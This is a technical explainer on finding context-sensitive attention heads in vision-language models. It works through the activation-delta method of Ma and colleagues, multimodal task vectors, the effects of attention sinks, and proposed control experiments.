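# Finding context-sensitive attention heads in vision-language models by comparing activations with and without in-context examples

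## Attention heads, in-context examples and task vectors

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. It often answers a question better when the question follows a few worked examples, each with its own image and answer, even though the model's weights stay the same. Attention heads are the units in the model that carry information from one position in the input to another. Researchers want to know which heads respond to such examples, and whether the same heads respond from task to task.

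One way to find the attention heads that respond to in-context examples is to run the model twice on the same question, once alone (the query-only run) and once with worked examples in front (the query-context run), and compare each head's output in the two runs. Ma, Gou and colleagues (2025) proposed this comparison in *Where and What Matters* and called the heads with the largest differences context-sensitive. They wanted to identify these heads so they could choose where in the model to store what it learns from the examples.

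### How images and words become one sequence

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector. A vision-language model adds a vision encoder, a second network that cuts an image into patches and produces a vector for each. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024) compares two common ways to connect the encoder to the language model. A cross-attention model keeps the image vectors separate from the text and adds layers to the language model that take information from them. A fully autoregressive model converts the image vectors into the same format as word vectors and inserts them into the text, so the language model processes text and image tokens as a single sequence.

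Ma and colleagues looked for context-sensitive heads in two models, Qwen-VL and Idefics2, which both work the second way. *Qwen-VL* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes an encoder that cuts a 448-by-448-pixel image into 1,024 patches, each 14 pixels wide. An adapter compresses these to 256 vectors, and two special tokens mark where the image begins and ends. Idefics2 compresses more heavily, from 729 vectors to 64, because Laurençon and colleagues saw no gain from keeping more. In both models, visual tokens and word tokens then pass through the same layers and attention heads.

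### What an attention head computes

The language model is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads working in parallel. Heads are the components that move information between token positions, which is why *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) searched only the heads for task information.

Take the last token of a prompt, say the colon after "Answer". A head computes a query vector from that token (the word has nothing to do with the test question, which researchers also call the query). From every token up to and including the last, it computes a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head's output is then

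z = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

where vᵢ is the value vector of token i and αᵢ is its weight. In other words, the output is a weighted average. If almost all the weight falls on one token, z is almost exactly that token's value vector.

This z is the head's activation. The layer then joins the activations of all its heads end to end, multiplies them by an output matrix and adds the result to the token's hidden state, the vector that each layer updates and passes to the next. Ma and colleagues record the activation before that multiplication, whereas Todd and colleagues use each head's contribution after it.

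The last token is treated differently from the others because the model predicts the first token of its answer from that position. It is also the only token that can draw on the whole prompt, since tokens cannot attend to later ones.

The configuration file for Qwen-VL on Hugging Face lists 32 layers, with 32 heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023) gives the same three figures for the language model inside Idefics2. Each model therefore has 1,024 heads, excluding those in the vision encoder, and a pair of numbers (layer, head index) identifies each one. Unlike Qwen-VL, Mistral 7B has only eight sets of keys and values per layer, so four heads share each set and average the same value vectors, each using its own weights.

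### In-context learning with images

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) illustrates it with a prompt that pairs apple with red and lime with green, then ends with corn, which the model completes with yellow. In the visual version, each example, or shot, has an image, a question and its answer, and the prompt ends with a new image and question.

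The ability depends a good deal on training. Laurençon and colleagues trained Idefics2 partly on OBELICS, a collection of web documents in which text alternates with 350 million images, and Bai and colleagues also trained Qwen-VL on mixed sequences of images and text. In-context examples can raise accuracy considerably, but they don't always help. Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, tested Qwen-VL on questions about photographs from blind users and found that accuracy rose from 35.2% with no examples to 42.0% with four and 49.8% with 25. On a different set of questions, four examples lowered Idefics2's accuracy from 52.4% to 51.5%.

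In-context examples with images use a lot of context length, memory and time. Qwen-VL accepts at most 8,192 tokens and uses 256 per image, so 32 images would leave no room for text. It was trained on mixed sequences of only 2,048 tokens, which can hold seven images once the start and end markers are counted. Memory also limits the number of examples, and Huang and colleagues could fit no more than 25 on a graphics card with 48 GB. The model also has to process the examples again for each new question. In their timings of another model, VILA-1.5-8B, a hundred runs took 1.1 minutes with no examples and 3.3 minutes with sixteen.

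Idefics2 uses 64 tokens per image, which leaves more room in its context. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), Qwen2-VL replaced the fixed token count of Qwen-VL with one that grows with the size of the image. *VTCBench* (2025) reports that an image of 896 by 896 pixels takes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL. Qwen-VL used a third to a quarter as many for the same image.

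### Task vectors

Hendel and colleagues tested whether in-context examples leave a compact trace inside text-only models that can replace the examples. They ran a model on a prompt with examples and a dummy question, and recorded the last token's hidden state at one layer. Then they ran the model on a real question without examples and overwrote the hidden state at the same layer with the recorded one. Across 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, this kept roughly 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the examples gave. Without the examples or the recorded state, the models reached only 10 to 20%.

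The recorded state is called a task vector, a name that earlier meant a direction in the space of a model's weights. A further experiment tested what happens when the vector and the examples conflict. The examples in the prompt demonstrated one task (give the next letter), while the inserted vector came from another (capitalize the letter). The model performed the vector's task 77% of the time, which is good evidence that the vector steers the model even when the examples are still in the prompt.

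In concurrent work, Todd and colleagues traced the information to particular heads. They gave a model examples with scrambled answers, replaced one head's output with its average from prompts with correctly answered examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, a text model with 448 heads, they kept the ten heads with the largest effect and summed their average outputs. Adding this sum, which they named a function vector, to the hidden state of a prompt with no examples raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

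*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) sets a useful standard for calling something a task vector. Inserting the vector must bring the model close to its performance with real examples and above its performance with none. By that standard, task vectors exist in many models, including visual ones. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) calls their mechanism poorly understood and conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples that precede it.

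Using the technique requires deciding what to insert and where to insert it, two questions that Ma and colleagues explicitly separate. Hendel and colleagues replaced a whole hidden state at a single layer, so they could choose the layer by trying one after another and keeping the best. An exhaustive search is infeasible for individual heads, because a model with 1,024 heads has more than 10³⁰⁸ possible subsets of them.

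The visual tasks are also less clearly defined than the early textual ones. A single vector might encode a rule like "country to capital", but assorted questions about photographs share no such rule. Their examples may mostly convey the expected style of answer, such as how short it should be or when to decline. Hendel and colleagues warned that more complex tasks might need more than one vector.

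### Multimodal Task Vectors

Huang and colleagues extended task vectors to vision-language models with a three-step method called Multimodal Task Vectors (MTV). Its main novelty is that it chooses which activations to insert and which attention heads to insert them into separately, using different data for each choice.

The first step produces one mean vector per attention head. For visual question answering, Huang and colleagues build 100 prompts, each with four randomly chosen examples and a question. They run the model on every prompt, record each head's activation at the last token, and average it over the 100 runs. Each mean therefore draws on 400 examples, many more than would fit in one prompt.

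The second step chooses the heads. Each head starts with a random probability of being selected. The algorithm takes a new example in the same format as the final test (a bare question if the test uses bare questions) and draws 32 random sets of heads according to the current probabilities. For each set, it overwrites the selected heads with their mean vectors, runs the model, and computes the loss on the first token of the correct answer. Ordinary gradient descent cannot directly adjust the yes-or-no choice of whether to select a head, so the algorithm updates the probabilities with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes choices more likely when they led to good scores. After 100 examples, a random draw from the learned probabilities gives the final set of heads.

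The third step takes place at inference. The user supplies only the new image and question, and the model runs as usual except that the mean vectors replace the activations of the chosen heads. The weights don't change, and the examples take up no tokens. However, the replacement discards whatever the chosen heads would have contributed about this particular image and question. This is a strong reason to choose the heads carefully, since a head that carries details of the new image is a poor place for a stored average.

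Huang and colleagues tested MTV on four datasets that Ma and colleagues later used as well, with DTD as a fifth:

- VizWiz pairs photographs taken by visually impaired people with the questions they asked aloud about them, and "unanswerable" counts as a possible answer.
- OK-VQA has over 14,000 questions that require knowledge from outside the image.
- DTD is a collection of textures for the model to classify.
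- Flowers covers 102 species of flower.
- CUB covers 200 species of bird.

For Flowers and CUB, Huang and colleagues turned classification into a choice between two options. The prompt shows one labelled image from each of two species and then a third image, and the model answers A or B. Random guessing would be right half the time. They therefore count two example images as one shot in these datasets.

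MTV's weak point is its second step. It runs the model 3,200 times, with 32 draws for each of 100 examples, and each run tests a whole set of heads at once, so its score gives little information about any single head. Ma and colleagues timed the search at 6,000 seconds on VizWiz and report that repeated searches return inconsistent locations, some with little or no influence on the model's predictions. Part of the inconsistency may come from the random draw at the end, and two different sets of heads could in principle work equally well, but selecting heads with no influence on the answer is harder to justify.

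They replace the search with the activation delta, the average size of the difference between a head's activation in the query-context run and in the query-only run. Finding locations this way took 88 seconds. Much of the time saved comes from skipping the trial insertions, but without them the ranking uses no information about whether a head affects the answer.

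## How the activation difference is computed and heads are chosen

Ma and colleagues call their method Sensitivity-aware Task Vector insertion, or STV. Its first stage chooses the heads, and a second stage chooses a vector to insert at each one. The first stage needs only ordinary runs of the model and some arithmetic:

1. Take a question with its image, and S solved examples.
2. Run the model on the question alone and record the activation of every head.
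3. Put the examples in front of the question, run the model again and record the activations again.
4. For each head, subtract the first activation from the second and take the length of the result.
5. Repeat with other questions, T in all, and average each head's lengths.
6. Rank the heads by this average and keep the top K.

In symbols, the score of head h in layer l is

Δ̄ₗₕ = (1/T) Σₜ ‖Aₗₕ(cₜ) − Aₗₕ(qₜ)‖₂

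where t runs from 1 to T. Here qₜ is the t-th question with its image, and cₜ is the same question with its S examples in front. Aₗₕ is the head's activation on that input. The double bars stand for the L2 norm, which is ordinary length: the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The scores of all the heads form a table Δ̄ with one row per layer and one column per head index. The selection rule is then

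Λ = TopK(Δ̄, K)

where Λ is the set of K pairs (l, h) with the highest scores. The rule always returns K heads, even if the last head inside the set barely beats the first one outside it. The correct answer to the test question plays no part, although the in-context examples do come with their answers.

Ma and colleagues set K to 64, or one head in sixteen, though they fixed it at 300 in an experiment on the choice of vectors. They probably used S = 4 and T = 100, since they list STV as using 400 examples and their diagram of the method gives each of the T questions four examples. However, they also describe their data as 100 in-context examples in a 4-shot format, which taken literally would fill only 25 prompts without reusing any examples. MTV computes its mean vectors with the same S and T.

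On that reading, the first stage takes 200 runs of the model. MTV's learned search needs 16 times as many runs but took 68 times as long on VizWiz (6,000 seconds against 88), even though its runs use bare questions, which are shorter than prompts with four examples. Ma and colleagues don't break the times down, so it is unclear what explains the rest of the difference. Both methods used 19.8 GB of GPU memory.

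### Details the paper leaves out

*Where and What Matters* doesn't specify which token's activation goes into the formula, which uses a single vector for each run. Huang and colleagues use the last token, and Ma and colleagues build on their framework, so the last token is the natural guess. It is also the same word or punctuation mark in both runs. The vector could instead be an average over all the question's tokens, since they also appear in both runs. Averaging could rank the heads differently, giving higher scores to those that respond to the examples while the model is still processing the image or the first words of the question.

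On Flowers and CUB, the model can't know what A and B stand for without the two labelled images in the prompt, so the query-only run presumably keeps them. Ma and colleagues' "zero-shot" accuracies on CUB, 56.5% for Qwen-VL and 88.7% for Idefics2, support this because they are identical to those Huang and colleagues reported with one labelled pair in the prompt. If the run does keep the images, the activation deltas on these two datasets measure the effect of adding more examples to a prompt that already has some.

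The paper refers to an appendix for further details, but the November 2025 preprint ends with its reference list. Ma and colleagues promised a code release in the preprint's abstract, but the abstract of the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026 doesn't mention one.

### A worked ranking

Suppose a model has three heads, A, B and C, each with activations of just two numbers, and that T is 2.

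| Head | Question | Alone | With examples | Difference | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (3, 4) | (4, 4) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| A | 2 | (4, 3) | (5, 3) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | 1 | (0, 4) | (2, 4) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| B | 2 | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 2 |
| C | 1 | (0.3, 0) | (0, 0.4) | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | (0, −0.3) | (−0.3, 0.1) | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |

The average lengths are 2 for B, 1 for A and 0.5 for C. With K = 1 the rule selects B, and with K = 2 it selects B and A.

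This result is awkward for anyone who wants to store the effect of the examples in a fixed vector. Adding (1, 0) to head A's activation reproduces the effect exactly on either question. Head B shifts right on one question and left on the other, so no single vector reproduces both shifts. The best compromise is their average, (0, 0), which changes nothing. B still ranks first because the formula averages the lengths of the shifts, so their opposite directions don't cancel.

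### Constant and query-specific shifts

A short derivation separates the part of the shift that a fixed vector can reproduce from the part that it can't. Let Δ be a head's difference on a randomly drawn question and set of examples, and let E denote the average over such draws. Write Δ = μ + ε, where μ = EΔ is the average shift and ε is the remainder, which averages to zero. Then

‖Δ‖² = ‖μ‖² + 2μ·ε + ‖ε‖²

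The middle term disappears on averaging because Eε = 0. The average of ‖ε‖² is the sum of the variances of Δ's coordinates, which is the trace of its covariance matrix. This gives

E‖Δ‖² = ‖EΔ‖² + tr Cov(Δ)

The first term on the right is the constant shift and the second is the part that varies from prompt to prompt. For head A the split is 1 = 1 + 0, and for head B it is 4 = 0 + 4.

STV averages the lengths themselves instead of their squares, which introduces a correction. The average squared length equals the square of the average length plus the variance of the length, so for a large sample

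(STV's score)² = ‖EΔ‖² + tr Cov(Δ) − Var‖Δ‖

A high score can therefore come from a constant shift, a varying one or a mixture, and the score alone can't distinguish them. Ma and colleagues write that averaging over T iterations makes the estimate stable. Averaging does stabilize the estimate of the average length, but adding questions doesn't reduce the varying part's contribution. If B kept alternating, it would score 2 after either a hundred or ten thousand questions.

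Some of the variation may come from the questions, and some from the choice of the four examples that precede each one. STV gives each question only one set of examples, so separating these two sources would require running each question with several different sets.

The argument so far concerns adding a fixed vector to a head's activation, but STV replaces the activation with a fixed vector. If v is the replacement, its average squared error is E‖A(c) − v‖². This is smallest when v is the mean of A(c), which leaves an error of tr Cov(A(c)). The remaining error depends on how much the head's output varies from question to question with the examples in place, not on the query-only run. A constant shift therefore doesn't guarantee that replacing a head's activation will cause little error. Head A's shift is constant, but its outputs with examples, (4, 4) and (5, 3), differ, so replacing both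 with their mean leaves an error of 0.5. The error for head B is 4, so A is still the better choice.

A shift can also keep one direction while its size changes with the question. *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks* (2025) uses a shift vector of this kind for each head. Its method outperformed earlier shift-vector methods on Idefics-9b and Idefics2 in visual question answering and captioning. This is only mild evidence that real shifts vary in size, because the method also differs from earlier ones in three other ways.

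### Other ways to score the change

These weaknesses suggest several alternative scores. Ma and colleagues didn't compare their score with any of them, so their value for choosing heads remains to be tested. The three heads above show how much the choice could matter:

| Head | STV's score | Divided by usual norm | Cosine distance | Length of mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1 |
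| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.16 | 0.5 |

The raw length of a head's activation delta depends on the head's scale, which is partly arbitrary. If we multiply a head's value vectors by ten and divide the matching part of the output matrix by ten, the model's output stays the same, but the head's activation delta becomes ten times as large. In Idefics2, where four heads share their value vectors, this rescaling works on all four at once. Dividing the score by the average length of the head's query-only activation removes the dependence on scale. It also favours heads with small outputs, such as C, which moves from last place to first.

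A relative score could easily mislead, because some heads with small outputs hardly matter. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways to detect inactive heads in 14 text-only models. For each input, they identified the suspected heads and set their outputs to zero, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The most reliable sign of an inactive head was an output much smaller than the average for its layer. A relative score would need a minimum output size to keep such heads from ranking highest.

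**Cosine distance** is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two activations, averaged over the questions. It also ignores scale, and it gives higher scores to heads whose output changes direction. A head whose output doubled in length without changing direction would score zero. The angle is unreliable for very short activations, since a tiny change in the activation can change it a lot.

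**Length after the output matrix.** Multiplying the difference by the head's part of the output matrix before taking its length also addresses the arbitrary scale. The product is the change in what the head adds to the token's hidden state, so the rescaling trick does not affect it. This measure favours heads whose differences the output matrix amplifies.

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, tested a similar score in text-only models. They adapted FLAP, a pruning method that scores heads by their weights and activations and removes the lowest-scoring ones. Contrastive-FLAP multiplies the size of the weights by the length of the difference between activations on two prompts, one of which lacks information the task requires. For a task about pronouns, one prompt begins "So Emily is" and the other "That person is". The word "So" keeps the prompts the same length, so each token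 in one has a counterpart in the other. STV can't compare whole prompts this way because the in-context examples make one of its prompts much longer.

Andersen and colleagues checked the results against path patching, a slower technique that swaps activations between the two runs and measures the effect on the answer. They pruned GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, as far as they could while still matching the performance of the heads that path patching had found. FLAP and Contrastive-FLAP both kept about 86% of those heads, but Contrastive-FLAP removed 68% of all the model's heads on average, compared with 45% for FLAP. This supports scoring heads by a difference between two runs, but it doesn't show that including the weights helps, because both methods include them.

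The **length of the mean shift**, ‖EΔ‖, measures only the constant part, because the shifts are averaged before the length is taken. A now ranks first and B last. This variant suits a method that adds a fixed vector, but it needs a reasonable number of questions because random shifts cancel only gradually. With T independent draws, the expected squared length of the average shift is ‖EΔ‖² + tr Cov(Δ)/T. If B shifted left or right at random, it would score either 0 or 2 with equal probability after two questions, and typically about 0.2 after a hundred.

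A trained classifier can also find consistent shifts. *CAI* (2025) uses one to find heads in vision-language models that respond differently to caption requests than to other questions. For each head, the classifier takes the output at the last token and predicts which kind of request the model was answering. The method also blocks that token's attention to the text, so that the output reflects only the image. In the worked example, a classifier that draws a straight line could separate the outputs with examples from those without them for A and for C, but not for B.

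Such a classifier does not account for the size of the shift, so A and C would tie. It would also need to be tested on questions it was not trained on, because with 128 numbers per head and only 200 activations to fit, a linear classifier can almost always separate its training data, even when the labels are meaningless.

**Ranking within layers.** An activation is a weighted average of value vectors, so it can't be longer than the longest of them, and the difference between two activations can't exceed twice the length of the longest value vector in either run. Layers with longer value vectors can therefore produce larger differences. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the typical length of value vectors varies greatly with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, an average length of 1.0 can be the highest of any head in the first layer but the lowest in the 28th.

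One solution is to take the same number of heads from every layer, or two each for K = 64 and 32 layers, but this would include heads from layers where no head responds much to the examples. Dividing each score by its layer's average and then ranking all the heads together is more flexible. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did this with the length of a head's output, averaged over tokens. It changed the ranking considerably, and the resulting score was the best of their 12 in 8 of the 14 models. However, they were looking for inactive heads in a single run, so the result may not carry over to differences between two runs. Either correction would also hide a real difference between layers if the examples mainly affect heads at certain depths.

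## Why a head's output changes when examples are added

A head has a large activation delta whenever the examples change its output, whatever the reason. At the final token, the output can change because the head takes information directly from the examples, or because the information it takes from the question's tokens changes. A short derivation separates the two effects.

### Reading from the examples and inheriting a change

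In the query-only run, the head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors of the question's tokens, including those of its image. Call this average o. In the query-context run, the examples receive a share m of the attention and the question's tokens keep the remaining 1 − m. Let u be the weighted mean of the examples' value vectors and o′ the weighted mean of the question's, with the weights in each group rescaled to add up to one. The new output is mu + (1 − m)o′. Subtracting o and rearranging gives

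Δ = m(u − o′) + (o′ − o)

The reading term, m(u − o′), is the direct effect of attending to the examples. It is large when the head attends strongly to them and their values differ from the question's. The inherited term, o′ − o, is the change in what the head takes from the question.

Suppose m = 0.3, u = (2, 0) and o = o′ = (0, 1). The inherited term is zero, so Δ = 0.3 × (2, −1) = (0.6, −0.3), which has a length of about 0.67. Doubling every value vector while keeping the attention weights the same doubles this length to about 1.34, so the score again depends on the head's scale. With the original values, the head would have to put 60% of its attention on the examples to produce the same difference.

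In the first layer, the inherited term is zero for models that use rotary position encoding, such as Qwen-VL and Idefics2. Adding tokens to a softmax shrinks the weights of the existing tokens by a common factor, so their proportions change only if their scores change. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for rotary scores, which depend on position only through the distance between two tokens. Placing examples before the question moves all its tokens by the same amount, so the distances between them, and therefore their scores, stay the same.

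From the second layer on, the question's tokens already contain information from the examples, so their scores and values both change. A late head can therefore have a large activation delta even with m = 0, because earlier layers changed the tokens it attends to. Its high rank would then be poor evidence of where the model takes in the examples. Computing the two terms separately requires only the attention weights and value vectors from the existing runs, but Ma and colleagues report only the length of the total.

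The score should still include the inherited term, because it can carry a real effect of the examples. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on pictures edited to contradict what the models learned in training, such as a peacock with three legs. Without examples, models often answer that it has two. Sixteen examples raised accuracy on such pictures by 27.2 percentage points in the largest Qwen3-VL model and by 15.1 points in the 32-billion-parameter version, while accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed.

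Wang and colleagues also measured attention within the question's image. With examples in the prompt, the answer attended less to image tokens representing "peacock" and more to those representing legs. This shift appeared in two sizes of Qwen3-VL and two of Gemma-4. Blocking the "peacock" type of token had a similar benefit without any examples, raising the 32B model's counting accuracy by 14.2 points. A head that moves its attention from the bird's body to its legs would show this change in the inherited term, even if it did not attend to the examples.

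### Longer prompts and shifted positions

Any long text in front of the question can change a head's output, even if it has nothing to do with the task. This is clearest for a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens. If each of four examples is as long as the question, m is 0.8, and with u and o′ as above, the length of the difference grows to about 1.79. Unrelated text of the same length would get the same share of attention. The averages of two long stretches of tokens may be fairly similar, though, which would make the difference smaller.

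The shift in positions matters less under rotary encoding, except that it moves the question away from the prompt's first token, which stays in place. Many heads put most of their attention on that token, and in Qwen-VL, four example images alone add 1,024 tokens to the distance. To isolate this effect, a researcher could run the question without examples but number its tokens as if the examples came before them, leaving the first token at the start.

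### Attention sinks and massive activations

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that attracts a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token.

A head can output almost nothing by attending to a sink. Its attention weights must add up to one, but the first token's value vector is usually very short, so attending to that token produces an output close to zero. One head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, which has the shortest value vector in the prompt that Barbero and colleagues plotted.

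*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how such tokens arise in Llama and Qwen language models. An early feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, adds huge values to a few coordinates of certain tokens' hidden states. These values, called massive activations, persist until a block near the end cancels them. Before each attention step, the model rescales every hidden state to a standard size, so the few huge coordinates dominate and the affected tokens become nearly identical. Their keys also become nearly constant, and many heads learn to attend to these tokens by default.

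Whether a token develops massive activations depends far more on its position than on its meaning. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, over 98% of the vocabulary developed them when placed first. Periods and newlines can also develop them elsewhere in the text. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that they begin around the second layer of Llama-2-7B, where attention to the first token and the size of its hidden state rise sharply together. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces their trigger to a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input.

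Attention sinks can produce an activation delta without any information from the examples. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on a first token whose value vector is zero, and the other tokens' values average (0, 5). Its output is (0, 0.5). If a longer prompt lowers the first token's share to 80% and the average of the rest stays the same, the output doubles to (0, 1). Such a drop is plausible because Gu and colleagues found that the share of heads with a strong sink tends to fall as the text gets longer.

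Delimiters cause a related problem. Four examples add several newlines and periods, and any that become attention sinks give a head much the same input whatever the surrounding text. Attention to them raises m but carries little information about the examples. The resulting shift might also be similar across questions, so measuring only the constant part of the difference wouldn't remove it.

The first token also complicates the split into two terms, because it belongs to the question in the run without examples and to the examples in the run with them. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on a first token with a value of zero, and the question's other tokens average (0, 5). Its output is (0, 1) in both runs, so Δ is zero. But if we count the first token as part of the examples in the run that has them, then m = 0.8, u = (0, 0) and o′ = (0, 5). The reading term is then (0, −4) and the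 inherited term is (0, 4), so the split gives two large effects that cancel.

The fix is to start both prompts with the same token and count it as part of the question each time. That token can attend only to itself, so its value vector is the same in both runs. In the example above, both terms are then zero, as they should be.

Unrelated text of equal length is a good control for sinks if it is ordinary prose with the same first token and about as many delimiters. Gu and colleagues measured strong sinks in 97% of the heads of Mistral 7B, the language model inside Idefics2, when the input was natural text. The figure was 75% for random tokens and zero for a single repeated token. Padding the prompt with a repeated token could therefore change the heads' outputs by disrupting the sink.

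These effects may be weaker in models that gate each head's output. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with a gate that scales each head's output based on the current hidden state. Their measure of sinks fell from 46.0% to 6.4%, with almost no change in how well the model predicted text. Qwen-VL and Idefics2 don't have these gates.

### Extra images

Some image tokens are also attention sinks. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B that attract a lot of attention whichever word the model is processing. Most of them lie in the background, and they have massive activations in the same coordinates as the beginning-of-sequence marker. Blocking attention from the text to these tokens barely affected performance, whereas blocking attention to the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly.

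Each example image can add more such tokens, so a head may put considerable attention on the example images without using what they depict. Attention maps alone can't rule this out. It helps to multiply each weight by its value vector, as the reading term does. Kang and colleagues made a similar calculation and found that these tokens contributed much less to the text's hidden states than other image tokens.

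The obvious control is to blank out the example images or remove them. Blanking them is cleaner because it preserves the alternation of images and text and, in models with a fixed number of tokens per image, the prompt's length. Removing them changes both.

### Whether models use the text or the images

dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, tried both controls on captioning. They tested seven models with 4 to 9 billion parameters: two versions each of InstructBLIP, LLaVA and Idefics2, and one of OpenFlamingo. The captions came from three benchmarks, MS COCO, Flickr30K and NoCaps. For every test image, they retrieved the most similar images from the MS COCO training set and used them, with their captions, as examples. They then repeated the test with black squares in place of the example images, and again with the captions alone.

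Most models did about as well with black squares as with the real images. Both InstructBLIP models even improved on Flickr30K and NoCaps. Removing the images had mixed effects:

| Model | Effect of removing the example images |
|---|---|
| Idefics2, base version | Sharp drop, especially with few examples |
| InstructBLIP with Vicuna | Sharp drop, especially with few examples |
| Idefics2, instruction-tuned | Much less affected than the base version |
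| OpenFlamingo | No significant difference |
| Both LLaVA models | Improvement |
| InstructBLIP with Flan-T5 | Improvement |

The performance of the base version of Idefics2 seems to depend more on having something in the image positions than on the pictures themselves, since replacing them with black squares hardly hurts it. dos Santos and colleagues attribute the drop when images are removed to the format, because the model learned from documents in which images and text alternate. They also found no substantial difference in how the models they examined distributed their attention with real example images and with black ones.

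However, the design favours text over images. Because the example images resemble the test image, their captions may describe it fairly well, and a model can use those captions without using the example images. The result is strong evidence about captioning with retrieved examples, but weaker evidence about tasks where the examples are random or the answer depends on comparing images.

*Watch and Learn* (Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks of the second sort with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. In one task, the model has to work out from the examples which arithmetic operation to apply to numbers in an image. On two such tasks, it scored 99.8% when the examples were in text form. With images, it scored 78.3% when the instruction hinted at the task and 44.8% when the instruction was only to look at the examples. The model also scored almost perfectly when it first transcribed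 the images into text, so it could extract the relevant details from images but learned much less from examples in that form.

A further test shows that it did learn something. Shabtay and colleagues altered the examples in several ways on five tasks, always with an instruction that didn't reveal the rule. The accuracies with four examples were:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct | 66.6% |
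| Images shuffled among the examples | 36.1% |
| Answers shuffled among the examples | 35.7% |
| None | 32.4% |
| Correct examples of a different rule | 16.4% |

Shuffling the images or shuffling the answers removed nearly all the benefit of the examples. It makes sense that the two hurt performance equally, because both break the link between each image and its answer. In some tasks, shuffled answers might also hurt a model that used only the text, but here the text alone doesn't contain the rule, so the claim that these models ignore example images is too strong.

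Wrong answers in the examples can matter much less when the question already states the task. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, where the question might ask directly for the number of legs, shuffling the answers made little difference to smaller models. VizWiz and OK-VQA also ask explicit questions. Given this and the size and age of Qwen-VL and Idefics2, the examples in STV's tests on these datasets probably work largely through their text.

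The text conveys the format of the answer, among other things. A head could have a large activation delta because it responds strongly to this format, without using any information from the example images. Whether that counts as learning the task is partly a matter of definition, since accuracy on these datasets depends on the wording of the answer. But it isn't visual learning, so a large delta alone can't show that visual learning has occurred.

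Training can change this balance. Shabtay and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on examples whose rule the model could infer only from the images and their answers. With four examples, its accuracy rose from 66.6% to 88.6%, and shuffling the answers now lowered accuracy by 52.3 points instead of 30.9. Researchers could test the score by computing activation deltas in the original and fine-tuned models, with real and with blank example images. If the score tracks visual learning, blanking the images should change it more in the fine-tuned model.

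### Matching each cause to a control

Each control replaces the examples with something that lacks one of their properties and keeps as many of the others as possible.

| Cause to isolate | What to put before the question |
|---|---|
| Length, position and text sinks | Unrelated prose of equal length, with the same first token and similar delimiters |
| Content of the example images | The same examples with blank images |
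| Presence of extra images | The same examples with the images removed, compared with blank images |
| Answer format | Examples from another task with the same style of answer |
| Link between image and answer | The same examples with wrong or shuffled answers |
| Order of the examples | The same examples in a different order |

Order matters because OpenFlamingo and the first Idefics tend to repeat the answers of the most recent examples, according to earlier work described by dos Santos and colleagues. If reordering the examples changes a head's output a lot, the head may be responding mainly to whichever example comes last.

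Large-norm heads need a separate correction, since they can score high with any of these prompts. One option is to divide by the head's usual output size, but this carries the risks described earlier for nearly inactive heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues estimate that looking for heads that attend mostly to the first token misses more than 7% of these inactive heads, because a head can also produce a tiny output by spreading its attention over several tokens with short value vectors.

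The control run should replace the query-only run in the formula, so that the score is the length of the difference between a head's activation with real examples and its activation in the control run. Subtracting two ordinary scores can miss a difference in direction. If real examples shift a head's activation by (1, 0) and unrelated text shifts it by (0, 1), both scores are 1 and their difference is zero, even though the two activations are about 1.41 apart.

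This comparison needs its own baseline, because swapping one set of correct examples for another also changes a head's output. Wrong answers can reveal something about the link between image and answer only if they change the output more than a new set of correct examples does.

Examples from another task are the hardest control to interpret because they can themselves change the model's answers. In the experiment by Shabtay and colleagues, examples of a different rule halved the model's accuracy compared with no examples, presumably because it applied the wrong rule. A head that responds the same way to examples from both tasks is probably reacting to something they share, such as length or format, while a head that responds differently may carry information about either task.

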